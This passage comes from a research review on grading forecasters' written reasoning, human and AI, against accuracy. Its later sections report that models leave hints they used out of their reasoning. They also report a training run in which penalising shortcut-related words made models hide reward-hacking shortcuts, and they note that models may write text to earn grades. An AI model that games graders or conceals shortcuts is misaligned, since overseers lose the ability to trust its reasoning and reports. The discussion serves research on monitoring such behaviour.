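| Middle | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Top | 0.02 | 0.08 |

The Brier score may cause part of this pattern, because it squares errors. Reducing a forecaster's error from 30 percentage points to 20 improves the expected score by 0.05, but reducing it from 10 points to zero improves it by only 0.01. Even a perfect grader would find the largest differences among the least accurate forecasters. But this can't be the full explanation. On a later set of questions, the researchers measured accuracy by rank, which doesn't exaggerate large errors, and the markers were again most informative in the bottom third.

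The AI's forecast of a 7% chance that colds will halve by 2040 would probably avoid a very low grade, because its explanation mentions fifty years of failed vaccine work, considers the timetable and fits the number. If the markers work on AI-written explanations, avoiding a very low grade would be some evidence that 7% is not badly wrong. It would be little help in deciding whether 3% or 15% would have been better.

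### Compared with track records and updating habits

A buyer of forecasts may have other information, such as the forecaster's past accuracy. The researchers compared several signals using one year of the tournament to predict the next, with 990 forecaster records in all. The table gives each signal's correlation with accuracy, averaged over three pairs of years. It omits the sign of the correlation for updates, because smaller updates go with higher accuracy.

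| Signal | Single forecasts | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Markers | 0.16 | 0.55 |
| Past accuracy | 0.13 | 0.70 |
| Size of updates | 0.13 | 0.57 |
| Number of forecasts per question | 0.09 | 0.52 |
| Older text measures | 0.05 | 0.43 |
| Length of explanation | 0.03 | 0.30 |

Past accuracy is clearly the best guide to a forecaster, but the markers do slightly better on single forecasts. They also need only one explanation, while past accuracy takes months to build up and updating habits show only once someone has revised some forecasts. The researchers multiplied each person's accuracy by the share of questions the person had answered, and they also used the number of questions answered to calculate the markers' grade. The forecaster-level figures therefore need some caution, and some of the 0.55 may reflect how active people were.

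These correlations were calculated separately, so they don't show how much the markers add to what a forecaster's record already predicts. If the markers and past accuracy contained completely separate information about single forecasts, using both would give a correlation of about 0.21. Any overlap would normally reduce this.

The researchers also tested whether the signals could improve a crowd's forecast. They took the first 30 forecasts on each question, kept the 10 or 20 with the best grades and averaged them. Choosing people by past accuracy or by their average marker grade helped most clearly. Choosing individual forecasts by their own grades did little, especially when the researchers took the median. This fits the earlier finding that the markers mainly detect bad forecasts, since extreme forecasts have little effect on a median anyway. *Written Justifications are Key to Aggregate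 Crowdsourced Forecasts* (2021), however, reports that written justifications are useful for combining a crowd's forecasts, even without information about the forecasters.

### Questions resolved in 2025

The ACE questions had all resolved years before GPT-4o's training data ended in October 2023, so that data may have included the outcomes. GPT-4o's grades were therefore not reliably outcome-blind. It might, for example, have graded confidence more harshly when the forecaster had been wrong, as people do in experiments on outcome bias.

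To rule this out, the researchers used a newer study of team forecasting, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, whose 24 questions resolved in summer 2025. For each future quantity, the participants gave three values that they thought it had a 25%, 50% and 75% chance of falling below. The researchers ranked the forecasts on each question by accuracy. They reworded five of the pattern definitions to suit the new format but kept the weights from ACE.

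The markers correlated with accuracy at 0.16 across 42,809 forecasts and 0.46 across 2,221 forecasters, only slightly below the original figures. Memory of the outcomes can't explain these results. Nor can teamwork, because the participants wrote these explanations before discussing the questions with anyone. This is the strongest evidence in the paper that the grades predict accuracy. However, all 42,809 forecasts concern the same 24 questions. If several of the outcomes happened to favour careful writers, the correlations would be too high, and adding more forecasters would not correct them.

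### Agreement between scoring models

The results don't depend on using GPT-4o. The researchers rescored the ACE explanations with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and got correlations of 0.15 for forecasts and 0.54 for forecasters. Averaging the two models' scores gave 0.19 and 0.55, hardly better than using one model's scores.

The two models agreed 82% of the time on whether a pattern was present at all. This figure overstates their agreement, because many patterns are rare and two models can agree just by scoring them 0. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement, was 0.56, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement was high for "Statistical Reasoning" and "Teaming Agree", but little better than chance for some other patterns.

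Small changes to the prompt, such as shuffling the patterns, left about 90% of GPT-4o's scores the same. Asking about one pattern at a time left only 60% the same on a sample of 500 explanations. GPT-4o then gave 497 of the 500 the top score for "Forecast and Rationale Misalign", which would mean that nearly every explanation clearly contradicted its forecast. This did not happen when the prompt included the full list of patterns. A score from this grader therefore depends on what else the grader is asked to look for, as well as on the explanation. Someone who shortens the list to save money would have to test the grader again.

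### How human ratings compare

The human ratings from ACE are the usefulness ratings that forecasters gave in the accountability experiment by Chang and colleagues. Those that met the new study's criteria cover 5,190 explanations, with about 11 ratings each. The team-forecasting study also collected ratings, of how helpful each explanation was to someone revising a forecast. The correlations with accuracy were:

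| | Markers | Human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| ACE, single forecasts | 0.23 | 0.07 |
| ACE, forecasters | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 2025 questions, single forecasts | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| 2025 questions, forecasters | 0.46 | 0.33 |

The ACE raters strongly preferred long explanations. Their average ratings correlated at 0.62 with the square root of word count, although length was almost unrelated to forecast accuracy (−0.03). They also liked explanations full of checkable facts. Once the researchers controlled for length and the other patterns, extreme confidence was the strongest warning sign of an inaccurate forecast, but it barely affected the ratings.

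Schwartz, Rouhizadeh and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing Objective Recommendation Quality through Political Forecasting*, had already found something similar in ratings from the same experiment. They recorded whether readers changed their forecasts after reading an explanation, and whether the changes improved accuracy. Highly rated explanations led to more changes (a correlation of 0.45), but the changes were no more likely to be improvements (0.01). The square root of an explanation's length had a correlation of 0.59 with its ratings and 0.02 with improvement. Many explanations had led only one reader to change a forecast, so the measure of improvement is noisy. But the text contained some useful information, because a model that Schwartz and colleagues trained on the wording predicted improvement in new cases with a correlation of 0.21.

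Accurate forecasters tend to write longer explanations (the correlation was 0.24 in ACE), so length is a weak clue to who forecasts well. It helps little in deciding which individual forecast to trust.

The ACE raters also disagreed with one another. Two people's ratings of the same explanations had an average correlation of 0.33, close to the reliability of a single rater in the Melbourne experiment on intelligence reports. But this disagreement can't explain why the ratings predicted accuracy so badly. If all the raters are equally strict, the formula for averaging raters gives a reliability of about 0.85 for the average of 11 raters. The remaining random error would reduce a true correlation by only about 8%, so the raters' shared opinion had little to do with accuracy.

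### Was the comparison with people fair?

The ACE figures of 0.23 and 0.07 seem to show that an AI grader is much better than people at judging a single forecast. However, the grader had several advantages:

- **It saw the probability.** The human raters saw only the explanation. They couldn't notice that a cautious argument came with a forecast of 95%, and this kind of mismatch matters a great deal in the markers' grade.
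- **Its weights were fitted to accuracy.** The researchers used outcomes from the first three years to decide how much each pattern should count in the fourth. They used the human ratings as they were.
- **It may have known the outcomes.** The events were in the past when GPT-4o learned about the world, while the human raters were reading about questions that were still open.
- **It had a different task.** The raters judged usefulness, and an explanation can provide a useful fact even if its author draws the wrong conclusion from it.

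The published correlations allow a rough correction for one of these differences. If the human ratings had also been fitted to accuracy, using a formula that subtracted the credit people give for length, their correlation with the accuracy of single forecasts would have risen from 0.07 to about 0.12, still only half the markers' figure.

The 2025 questions are a better test because GPT-4o could not have known the answers. On these questions, the human ratings did slightly better on single forecasts. They also separated forecasts in the middle third from those in the top third, where the markers' grades were nearly flat. The human raters did this even though they again favoured length, which had a correlation of 0.53 with their ratings. The paper says that the ACE raters could not see the probabilities, but doesn't say whether these raters could see the forecasts. If they could, that might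 explain some of the improvement. The difference between 0.19 and 0.16 is statistically significant if all the forecasts are independent, but with only 24 questions, it could easily reverse in another test.

The markers' advantage in identifying good forecasters is more convincing. It appeared in both datasets, and in the 2025 data it was large, at 0.46 against 0.33. In ACE, the difference between 0.50 and 0.40 could be due to chance, since it is based on 141 people. For single forecasts, the evidence doesn't show that either people or the markers are better. The two sets of grades correlated at only 0.26 on the 2025 forecasts, so combining them might work better than using either alone. If their separate correlations with accuracy held, the best combination would correlate with accuracy at about 0.22.

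### What changed when forecasters were trained

Karvetski, Huang and colleagues caution that an explanation is an imperfect record of reasoning. Forecasters may leave out their real reasons, or choose a number first and justify it afterward. AI systems have the same problem. All the evidence comes from forecasting studies, so it may not apply to medical advice or policy papers. The correlations also don't show that adopting the patterns makes anyone more accurate.

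The tournament's randomised training provides some evidence on that last point. The researchers compared 214 forecasters who took the probability course with 199 who did not, all of them new to the tournament that year. The trained forecasters wrote longer explanations, averaging 43 words compared with 29. After adjusting for length, they also scored higher on five patterns: using statistics, combining statistics with causes, following recommended practices, citing accessible news or data, and relying on facts. The course taught much of this, so the markers detected a real change in how people explained their forecasts.

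But the trained forecasters in this sample were no more accurate than the untrained ones, with an average standardised score of −0.12 compared with −0.13. The margin of error is about 0.2 standard deviations, so the comparison could easily have missed a benefit as small as the 0.09 that Karvetski and colleagues estimated from all four years of the tournament. The result therefore doesn't overturn the earlier finding that training helps.

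The weights in the forecaster-level grade make the lack of improvement less surprising. Four of the five patterns that training increased have a weight of zero, and the fifth, using statistics, has a weight of 0.001. The grade depends much more on avoiding oversimplification, watching the deadline and giving a probability that fits the argument. A rubric that gave a point for each of the five patterns would have graded the trained forecasters higher, although their forecasts were no better.

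## Do grades of AI reasoning track the accuracy of AI forecasts?

The evidence so far comes from explanations written by people. Researchers have also begun to grade the reasoning of AI systems, though mostly to find out why some systems do better than others. Someone who relies on a single AI forecaster needs instead to decide which of its forecasts to trust.

Four studies provide most of the evidence. Yang and colleagues graded the reasoning of models on Prophet Arena, their forecasting benchmark. *Evaluating Strategic Reasoning in Forecasting Agents* (Liptay, Schwarz and colleagues, 2026) looked for features that distinguished the most accurate AI forecaster. *WORLDREASONER* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning behind forecasts with an account of events compiled afterwards. *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) graded AI agents on practical tasks instead of forecasts.

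| Study | What the grader reads | What it scores | How people checked it | Comparison with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | A model's reasoning and forecast | Five qualities, from 1 to 5 | Scored 170 predictions with the same rubric | Between models |
| Liptay and colleagues | The final rationale | Which of ten principles are most prominent | Set aside two of the ten as misleading | Between forecasters |
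| Chi and colleagues | A map of causes, and the sources cited | Overlap with a reference built after the event | Checked 492 events in the references | Correct against incorrect forecasts |
| Wu and colleagues | Each step of an agent's work | Four qualities, from 0 to 1 | Scored 50 steps | Single attempts at tasks |

### Better models get better grades

Prophet Arena gives every model the same news summaries and betting-market prices, so the grades mainly reflect how models use information, not how well they search for it. To get enough text to grade, Yang and colleagues prompted the models to spell out their reasoning. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then gave marks from 1 (poor) to 5 (excellent) for choosing sources, extracting evidence, combining the evidence into an argument, turning the argument into a probability, and recognising uncertainty. These are some of the results:

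| Model | Choosing sources | Combining evidence | Average of all five marks | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high effort | 3.69 | 4.14 | 3.88 | 0.184 |
| GPT-5, minimal effort | 3.69 | 3.26 | 3.61 | 0.188 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.57 | 3.19 | 3.57 | 0.197 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.53 | 2.93 | 3.41 | 0.194 |
| GPT-4o | 3.07 | 2.32 | 2.79 | 0.198 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.97 | 2.29 | 2.68 | 0.219 |

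Eleven models have both grades and Brier scores. The average grade correlates at −0.87 with the Brier score, so models with better grades tended to be more accurate. The three weakest models account for much of this correlation. Among the other eight it is −0.61, which is compatible with no relationship given so few models.

A correlation between grades and accuracy across models is also weak evidence that grades track the accuracy of single forecasts. Newer and larger models tend to write better and forecast better, so a grader who noticed only the quality of the prose could rank the models roughly correctly. The same grader might be unable to tell GPT-5's good forecasts from its bad ones. Yang and colleagues don't report how grades compare with accuracy across individual forecasts.

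Even between models, large differences in grades sometimes go with tiny differences in accuracy. GPT-4o's average grade was 0.78 points below Gemini 2.5 Flash's, but their Brier scores were almost identical. GPT-5's grade for combining evidence rose from 3.26 at minimal effort to 4.14 at high effort, while its Brier score improved by only 0.004, within the margin of error.

Yang and colleagues conclude that further progress depends mainly on combining evidence better and turning it into probabilities better, because the stronger models already get similar scores on the other three qualities. That conclusion follows only if higher marks for these two skills lead to more accurate forecasts, which is in doubt. Prompting the models to spell out their reasoning made no significant difference to their forecasts, so some of the graded text may describe a judgment that the model would have made anyway.

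Accurate forecasts don't always need elaborate reasoning. A forecaster who copied the market price would have had a Brier score of 0.187 on Prophet Arena, and only two of the 23 model versions matched or beat that. In *When Should Forecasting Agents Reason?*, Wang (2026) compared forecasting procedures built from fixed rules. One that relied mainly on how often a data series had risen over similar periods averaged 0.184, while an imitation of a five-agent team with a supervisor averaged 0.205. A one-line appeal to past frequencies would probably lose marks under a rubric that rewards elaborate argument, even when nothing better is available.

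The human check on the judge is weaker evidence that its marks are sound than it appears. People scored 170 predictions without seeing the model's name or the judge's marks. Their marks differed from the judge's by 0.42 points on average, and more than 94% were within one point. But if people gave 60% of items a 4 and the rest a 3 or a 5, a judge that gave everything a 4 would differ from them by only 0.4 points on average and never by more than one, even though its marks would contain no information. A correlation between the two sets of marks would have been more useful. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, did not obviously favour itself, since its own forecasts came eighth of the eleven.

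### Finding evidence and judging it

Bench to the Future 2 is a benchmark by Liptay and colleagues at FutureSearch, the company whose system gave a 7% chance that colds would halve. It has 1,417 questions about the last three months of 2025. It uses pastcasting, in which a system forecasts outcomes that are already known, using only information from before they were known. The agents search a frozen collection of about 15 million documents, so researchers can rerun them under the same conditions. The benchmark has enough questions to detect differences of 0.004 in Brier score.

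The researchers tested four models in two ways, either letting them do their own research or giving them all the same ready-made summaries and not letting them search further.

| Model | Brier score with its own research | Brier score with shared summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.131 | 0.153 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.143 | 0.141 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.151 | 0.156 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.165 | 0.163 |

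Opus was the most accurate when it did its own research, but Gemini was better at judging the shared evidence. Opus's lead therefore seems to come from finding better information. This is a problem for anyone who grades only the rationale, because a well-argued rationale can lack a decisive fact the agent never found.

When it did its own research, Grok had the best calibration of the four but the worst refinement. A grader who rewards cautious, well-calibrated probabilities could therefore favour the least accurate forecaster.

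### What the best forecaster wrote about

Liptay and colleagues then built a more accurate forecaster. It combined methods such as averaging repeated runs, consulting forecasts on related questions, correcting for past miscalibration and checking rationales for bias. On 1,367 of the questions, it scored 0.119, compared with 0.130 for Opus.

To see what set it apart, they had Gemini 3.1 Pro read each final rationale and rank the ten CHAMPS KNOW principles from most to least prominent. The table shows how often some of the principles came in the top three:

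| Principle | Best forecaster | Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-mortem or post-mortem | 37.8% | 9.5% | 4.3% | 6.8% |
| Other perspectives | 20.3% | 5.1% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| Wildcards | 2.9% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Comparison classes | 38.9% | 34.1% | 36.5% | 24.4% |
| Hunting for information | 38.0% | 94.3% | 84.4% | 97.4% |
| *Brier score* | *0.119* | *0.130* | *0.141* | *0.152* |

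A pre-mortem considers how the forecast could turn out wrong. Liptay and colleagues conclude that the better forecaster differs mainly in its awareness of uncertainty and the limits of its knowledge.

However, the ranking measures prominence, not quality. A paragraph on ways the forecast might be wrong can leave the forecast unchanged, while a base rate given in half a sentence can determine it. The researchers also designed a structure for the best forecaster's rationales and let the other agents write theirs freely. If that structure requires a passage on how the forecast could fail, the 37.8% partly reflects the template. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that the format probably affects the ranks.

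Counting only the top three principles in each rationale also exaggerates the contrast. Hunting for information took one of the three places in 94% of Opus's rationales but in only 38% of the best forecaster's. Other principles had to fill the places it left open, so they would have become more common even if the forecaster had paid them no extra attention. Expert forecasters thought the comparison on hunting for information was unrealistic, and the researchers dropped it from their main chart, but that doesn't undo its effect on the other ranks.

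Some of the best forecaster's advantage may also be unrelated to how it reasons. Averaging the probabilities of four ordinary agents gave a score of 0.125, an improvement over Opus roughly two-fifths as large as the best forecaster's. Among the three ordinary agents, the frequency of pre-mortems doesn't follow the order of accuracy, since GPT-5.4's rationales included them more often than Gemini's.

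In the ACE tournament, post-mortems were associated with the worst average score, so the same letter of the checklist is associated with poor accuracy in one setting and good accuracy in another. Liptay and colleagues compared only the forecasters, so researchers would still have to compare one system's forecasts with and without pre-mortems to learn whether pre-mortems indicate anything about a particular forecast's accuracy.

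### What experts found in the worst forecasts

Liptay and colleagues also asked expert forecasters to read Opus's reasoning on 130 questions. These were the roughly 5% on which Opus was least accurate and the roughly 5% on which it did worst relative to the best forecaster. The experts judged most of the forecasts to be of high quality even so. On 24 of the 130 questions, or 18%, they found a significant error of reasoning that Opus also made when the researchers ran it again. The errors were of five kinds:

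- arguing that an extreme version of an event is unlikely, then marking down a milder version too
- sticking to a base rate after something has disrupted the process behind it
- analysing the question well, then retreating to a more conservative number
- misjudging whether political or business leaders will do what they say
- overlooking what those leaders have to gain or lose

A careful reader could spot the first and third from the text alone. The last two are harder to spot because the reader has to know something about the people involved.

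One question was whether Nigeria's university lecturers' union, ASUU, would begin a nationwide strike lasting at least a week between 15 October and the end of December 2025. The union had already started a two-week warning strike on 13 October, two days too early to count. Opus put the chance of a new strike at 72%, and at 75% on a second run. It cited the union's announced sequence of an ultimatum, a warning strike and then an indefinite strike, as well as union president Chris Piwuna's statement that the next phase "will be total and there will be no going back."

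The best forecaster put the chance of a qualifying strike at 30%. Its reasons were that talks had made progress on five of the union's seven demands, that the union usually gives the government several weeks after suspending a warning strike, and that universities close for Christmas. A national labour federation had also given the government four weeks to settle, which let the union wait without losing face. The union suspended its strike on 22 October and signed an agreement with a 40% pay rise on 23 December, so no qualifying strike took place.

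According to Liptay and colleagues, Opus mistook a bargaining position for a commitment. At the same press conference, Piwuna had said that the union would meet after the warning strike "to decide when to begin" an indefinite one. Opus noted the planned meeting during its research but left it out of its final argument. The researchers treat Piwuna's remark as a hedge, but it is a weak one because it says "when" and not "whether".

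A grader who didn't know the outcome would have seen many strengths in Opus's rationale. It correctly excluded the current strike, cited earlier ones, listed reasons the union might not escalate and gave a number that fitted the argument. Its main faults were that it gave too much weight to a threat and left out two patterns, the grace period and the Christmas closure. Only a grader who already knew about those patterns could have noticed the omission. The reasoning trace would have helped a grader spot the dropped meeting, which doesn't appear in the final rationale.

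Opus made a more serious omission in a Brazilian case. It gave a long-delayed recycling and circular-economy bill a 30% chance of passing the lower house by the end of the year. In 17 searches, it never mentioned COP30, the UN climate summit Brazil was about to host, which gave the government a strong reason to pass the bill. The best forecaster saw the connection and gave the bill a 70% chance, and it passed 12 days before the summit opened. On a second run, Opus came across the summit but still gave only 35%.

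These cases are persuasive, but they can't show that reasoning errors predict bad forecasts. The researchers chose all 130 questions by looking at outcomes, and the experts didn't review a matching set of successful forecasts. If 18% of Opus's good forecasts contained similar errors, finding one wouldn't help a reader tell a bad forecast from a good one. Liptay and colleagues acknowledge that they missed forecasts that were right for the wrong reason.

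They argue that comparing Opus with a better forecaster guards against hindsight, because that forecaster didn't know the outcomes either. The comparison helps only partly, because choosing the questions on which the better forecaster beat Opus by the most favours cases in which it disagreed with Opus and happened to land closer to the outcome.

### Grading with hindsight

Chi and colleagues compared correct and incorrect forecasts using WorldReasoner, their benchmark of 345 resolved questions. An AI agent answers each question as if on a past date, with access only to articles published before then. It submits a probability and its sources. In some versions of the test, it also submits a map of dated events showing which ones cause or prevent others.

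Another AI system, which knows the outcome, then reads later articles and draws its own map of what led to it. The reasoning score, called key-event recall, is the share of the five most important events on this reference map that also appear on the forecaster's map, with similar wording and a date within seven days. The evidence score, called source precision, is the share of the forecaster's sources that the reference map also uses.

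These are not process grades, because nobody can calculate them until the outcome is known. They address a related question, which is whether forecasters who identify what will matter are more often right. The main tests used six models on 120 of the questions. After removing cases in which a model might have learned the answer in training, Chi and colleagues had 525 forecasts in each version:

| Version | Accuracy | Key-event recall: correct / incorrect forecasts | Source precision: correct / incorrect forecasts |
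|---|---|---|---|
| Map of causes, no search | 56.6% | 5.1% / 4.7% | – |
| Search only | 68.8% | – | 63.7% / 61.5% |
| Search and map of causes | 64.4% | 10.8% / 8.0% | 62.6% / 48.0% |
| Search and map, one day before the outcome | 74.7% | 15.0% / 12.9% | 70.1% / 64.8% |

Correct and incorrect forecasts differ little in key-event recall. When agents could search and draw a map, correct forecasts included an average of 0.54 of the five key events and incorrect ones 0.40. Recall is low partly because some key events happen after the forecast date, so to match them the agent must predict both the events and roughly when they will occur.

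Source precision differs more clearly between correct and incorrect forecasts, at least in that version, where it is nearly 15 points higher for correct ones. The gap within a single model averages about 14 points, so it isn't just the result of better models citing better sources. But it ranges from 29 points for Gemini 3 Pro to −4 for DeepSeek V4 Flash, whose incorrect forecasts had slightly better sources than its correct ones.

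The scoring method probably widens these gaps. The reference explains what happened, so it is likely to use articles that pointed towards that outcome. An agent that predicted the outcome correctly would tend to cite the same articles, even if it had reasoned badly. Easy questions could also widen the gaps, if relevant articles are easier to find when the answer is fairly clear.

The references also contain mistakes. Human annotators accepted 68% of the 492 events they checked and rejected 23% for factual errors, such as a wrong date or a source that didn't support the event. They judged 26 events, about 5%, to be fabricated. They did not check every causal link or the scores that determined which events counted as most important. Random errors of this kind would make any real relationship between reasoning and accuracy look weaker.

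All six models were less accurate and had worse Brier scores when they drew a map as well as searching than when they only searched. This also matters for process grading, because the map made the reasoning easier to inspect without improving the forecast, much as the ACH matrix did for intelligence analysts. Chi and colleagues suggest that agents can find relevant evidence and still fail to turn it into a good probability. With search and a map one day before the outcome, GPT-4o had almost the same key-event recall as Gemini 3 Pro (12.6% and 13.3%), but it was right on 67% of questions and Gemini on 80%.

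### Tasks with an answer key

Of the four studies, only Wu and colleagues report a correlation between grades and individual results, and they studied practical tasks instead of forecasts. They tested 21 models on 320 tasks in a simulated workplace, such as reconciling a month's sales records or planning a trip. Claude Opus 4.8 graded every step of each attempt from 0 to 1 on whether it served the goal (g), was efficient (e), used the available information (i) and checked the results (v):

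step score = g × (0.4e + 0.4i + 0.2v)

The process score for an attempt is the average of its step scores. In one task, the agent had to find the size of a fish bag in a university paper and calculate the bag's volume. Claude Opus 4.7 got the right answer in six steps, but it opened an irrelevant page in the third. That step received marks of 0.3, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5 and scored 0.3 × (0.04 + 0.08 + 0.10) = 0.066, which lowered the average from about 0.78 to 0.66.

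Across attempts, process scores correlated with success at 0.466. If the scores of successful and failed attempts follow bell curves of equal width, a randomly chosen success has a higher process score than a randomly chosen failure about 75% of the time. The grader also agreed closely with people, and its marks on 50 steps had a correlation of 0.91 with the average of three experts' scores. When the researchers regraded attempts with four different AI judges, the average correlation between the judges was 0.81.

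Wu and colleagues also use the scores to pick out lucky passes, in which an agent succeeds despite a poor process. In one, the agent got full marks for its result but a process score of 0.38, because it spent steps 5 to 12 on irrelevant searches before finding the answer by chance. The example is convincing, but calling every low-scoring success lucky assumes that the process score is right. It would be better to test whether agents fail more often when they repeat tasks they passed with low process scores. The researchers ran each task three times, but their measure of consistency already requires a good process score, so it can't provide independent support.

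Some evidence suggests that the scores capture more than whether an attempt succeeded. The researchers trained small models on successful attempts, chosen either at random or by process score. The smallest model's average task score was 0.41 when trained on the high-scoring examples and 0.33 when trained on the random ones. However, the high-scoring examples may have come more often from stronger models or easier tasks, which would make them better training material for other reasons.

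Reasoning is harder to grade for forecasts than for ClawTrack tasks. Every ClawTrack task has a reference solution, and an AI model with access to that solution wrote most of the grading rubrics. For the sales task, top marks for planning require the agent to match three files by transaction number and specify five categories for the records, such as a full match or a missing invoice. The grader therefore has a description of the right approach, and the process score and the result depend partly on the same answer key. A forecast about whether colds will halve by 2040 has no reference solution yet, so no one can write a comparable rubric for it.

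An agent reconciling accounts can also check its work as it goes, for example by confirming that the transaction counts in its categories add up to the total. A forecaster can check its sources and arithmetic, but not whether the strike will happen.

Luck also matters much less when the result depends mainly on what the agent did. Suppose that half of all attempts follow a sound process and succeed 80% of the time, while the rest succeed 40% of the time. A perfect grader's scores would correlate with success at about 0.41, compared with only about 0.07 for single Brier scores in the earlier example of forecasters who said 0.7 and 0.9. A correlation of 0.466 on office tasks therefore doesn't show how well a similar grader would do on forecasts.

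### How AI explanations differ from people's

People's explanations vary enormously in quality. Many from the ACE tournament were very short, and the markers that Karvetski, Huang and colleagues tested were best at picking out the weakest. Today's AI models nearly always write fluent, complete and relevant explanations, so there are fewer obviously weak ones to pick out. On Prophet Arena, the eight strongest models scored within about 0.3 points of one another on choosing sources, extracting evidence and recognising uncertainty.

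A narrower range of quality makes any correlation with accuracy harder to find. The Explanation Quality Markers had a correlation of 0.19 with the accuracy of single human forecasts. If the relevant qualities varied half as much among AI explanations and the relationship were otherwise the same, the correlation would fall to about 0.10.

Some features of writing that help predict a person's accuracy may also be less useful for judging AI models. A person who writes a long explanation with historical comparisons has probably made an effort, and people who make an effort tend to forecast better. An AI model will write this way whenever a prompt asks it to. A difference in grades between two AI forecasters may therefore reflect their instructions, and developers could further weaken the link between grades and accuracy by using the grades as training rewards.

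AI forecasters also make mistakes that a rubric based on human errors may not cover. Karkar and Chopra (2026), in *Future Is Unevenly Distributed*, gave models forecasting questions with and without recent news articles. One question was whether applications for MATS would open in March. Without the articles, a model took MATS to be an academic programme and correctly said yes. With them, it decided that MATS was the Mid-America Trucking Show and said no. Reasoning about the wrong event could still be clear, well sourced and consistent with the forecast, so a grader would have to check that it answered the right question. In other cases, the models treated rumours as settled policy or gave too much weight to the latest headlines.

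The forecaster-level results that looked most promising for people are less useful for AI. Grades can save months of waiting for a person's track record, but an AI model can answer a thousand short-range questions in a pastcasting test, which measures its average accuracy directly. Judging a particular forecast remains hard.

AI systems make that problem easier to study because researchers can run the same system on the same question many times. Liptay and colleagues ran Opus eight times on each of 200 difficult questions. On about 38% of the questions, some of its forecasts were above 50% and others were below. A grader that could reliably pick the more accurate of two such runs would be useful, and neither the question's difficulty nor the model's general ability could explain its success.

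## Can a system earn a good grade without reasoning well?

A process grader can judge only what a system writes down, so a good grade can mislead in two ways. First, the text may not describe how the system reached its forecast. Second, once a developer uses the grades to choose forecasts or train a model, the system may learn to write text that earns good grades without becoming more accurate.

### Does the written reasoning lead to the answer?

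Researchers call written reasoning faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Suppose an AI forecaster finds a betting market that gives an event a 12% chance, adopts that number, and then writes an argument from base rates that arrives at 12%. The forecast may well be good, because market prices are hard to beat. But the argument played no part in producing the forecast, so grading the argument doesn't assess how the AI reached its answer.

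Nobody can read a model's real reasons directly, so the usual tests change something and see how the answer changes. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation would mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The explanations that left it out were longer on average, so a reader who takes length as a sign of care would have tended to prefer the unfaithful ones. Both models are old by now, and planted hints are artificial, but forecasting agents regularly see hints in market prices, other people's forecasts and confident headlines.

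Researchers can also delete a step from the written reasoning, or insert a mistake, and have the model continue from there. If the answer stays the same whatever they delete, the text probably did not produce it. A single unchanged answer is weak evidence of this, because a sound argument can still support its conclusion without one step if another step supports it too. For a forecast, researchers can remove the base rate and see whether the probability changes. On Prophet Arena, prompting models to spell out their reasoning did not significantly change their forecasts, which is at least a reason to run that test.

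Faulty reasoning is especially easy to miss when a question has only two possible answers. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied reward models, which are AI models that score or compare other models' answers during training. Each one picked the better of two responses and wrote a critique to justify its choice. When the choice was correct, the critique was still flawed 26% of the time for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a smaller specialised model. On maths problems, correct answers almost never came with invalid reasoning. Wang and colleagues attribute this difference to the fact that a maths problem has very many possible answers, so bad reasoning rarely arrives at the right one, while a guess between two options is right half the time. A yes-or-no forecast can also be right by luck despite bad reasoning.

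An AI model decided which critiques were flawed by comparing them with critiques that people had written, so it may have marked down some good points that nobody had thought of. Even so, models judged critiques much more accurately with a human critique for comparison than without one. On 49 critiques that the researchers had hand-labelled, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the right verdict 92% of the time when it could compare the main arguments with a human critique, but only 73% without one. For the weaker GPT-4o mini, the figures were 73% and 27%. The sample is tiny, but a grader reading a forecast about 2040 usually has to judge it unaided.

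### When training penalises what a model writes

A model's written reasoning becomes a worse guide to its behavior when training rewards or penalizes that reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of getting credit for a task without doing it as intended, such as writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem. Words associated with shortcuts became 61% rarer in the reasoning, so anyone judging the run by the reasoning would have seen great progress. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

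The details come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves increased by 26%. If the number of shortcuts grew in proportion, unmentioned ones became about four times as common (0.364 × 1.26 / 0.112 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the telltale words stayed about as frequent throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the change. The run was small and did not contribute to any product, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Google treats the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

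A process grade puts the same kind of pressure on the text if a developer uses it in training. Suppose a rubric takes marks off for ignoring base rates. A model can avoid the deduction by starting from a base rate, or by choosing a number first and adding a base rate afterwards, and the rubric rewards both equally.

### Why a proof is easier to grade than a forecast

Mathematics is the field where researchers have the most experience grading individual reasoning steps. A process reward model is an AI model trained to score each step of a solution, given the problem and the earlier steps. An outcome reward model is trained only to predict whether the final answer is right.

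In *Solving Math Word Problems with Process- and Outcome-Based Feedback*, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) found that feedback on steps and feedback on answers produced similar accuracy on school maths problems but differed in the reasoning they produced. Their best system had faulty reasoning behind 3.4% of its correct answers, compared with 14.0% for the previous best. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) collected 800,000 human labels for individual steps and used reward models to pick one solution from many attempts. The process reward model picked a correct solution on 78.2% of problems, and the outcome reward model did so on 72.4%.

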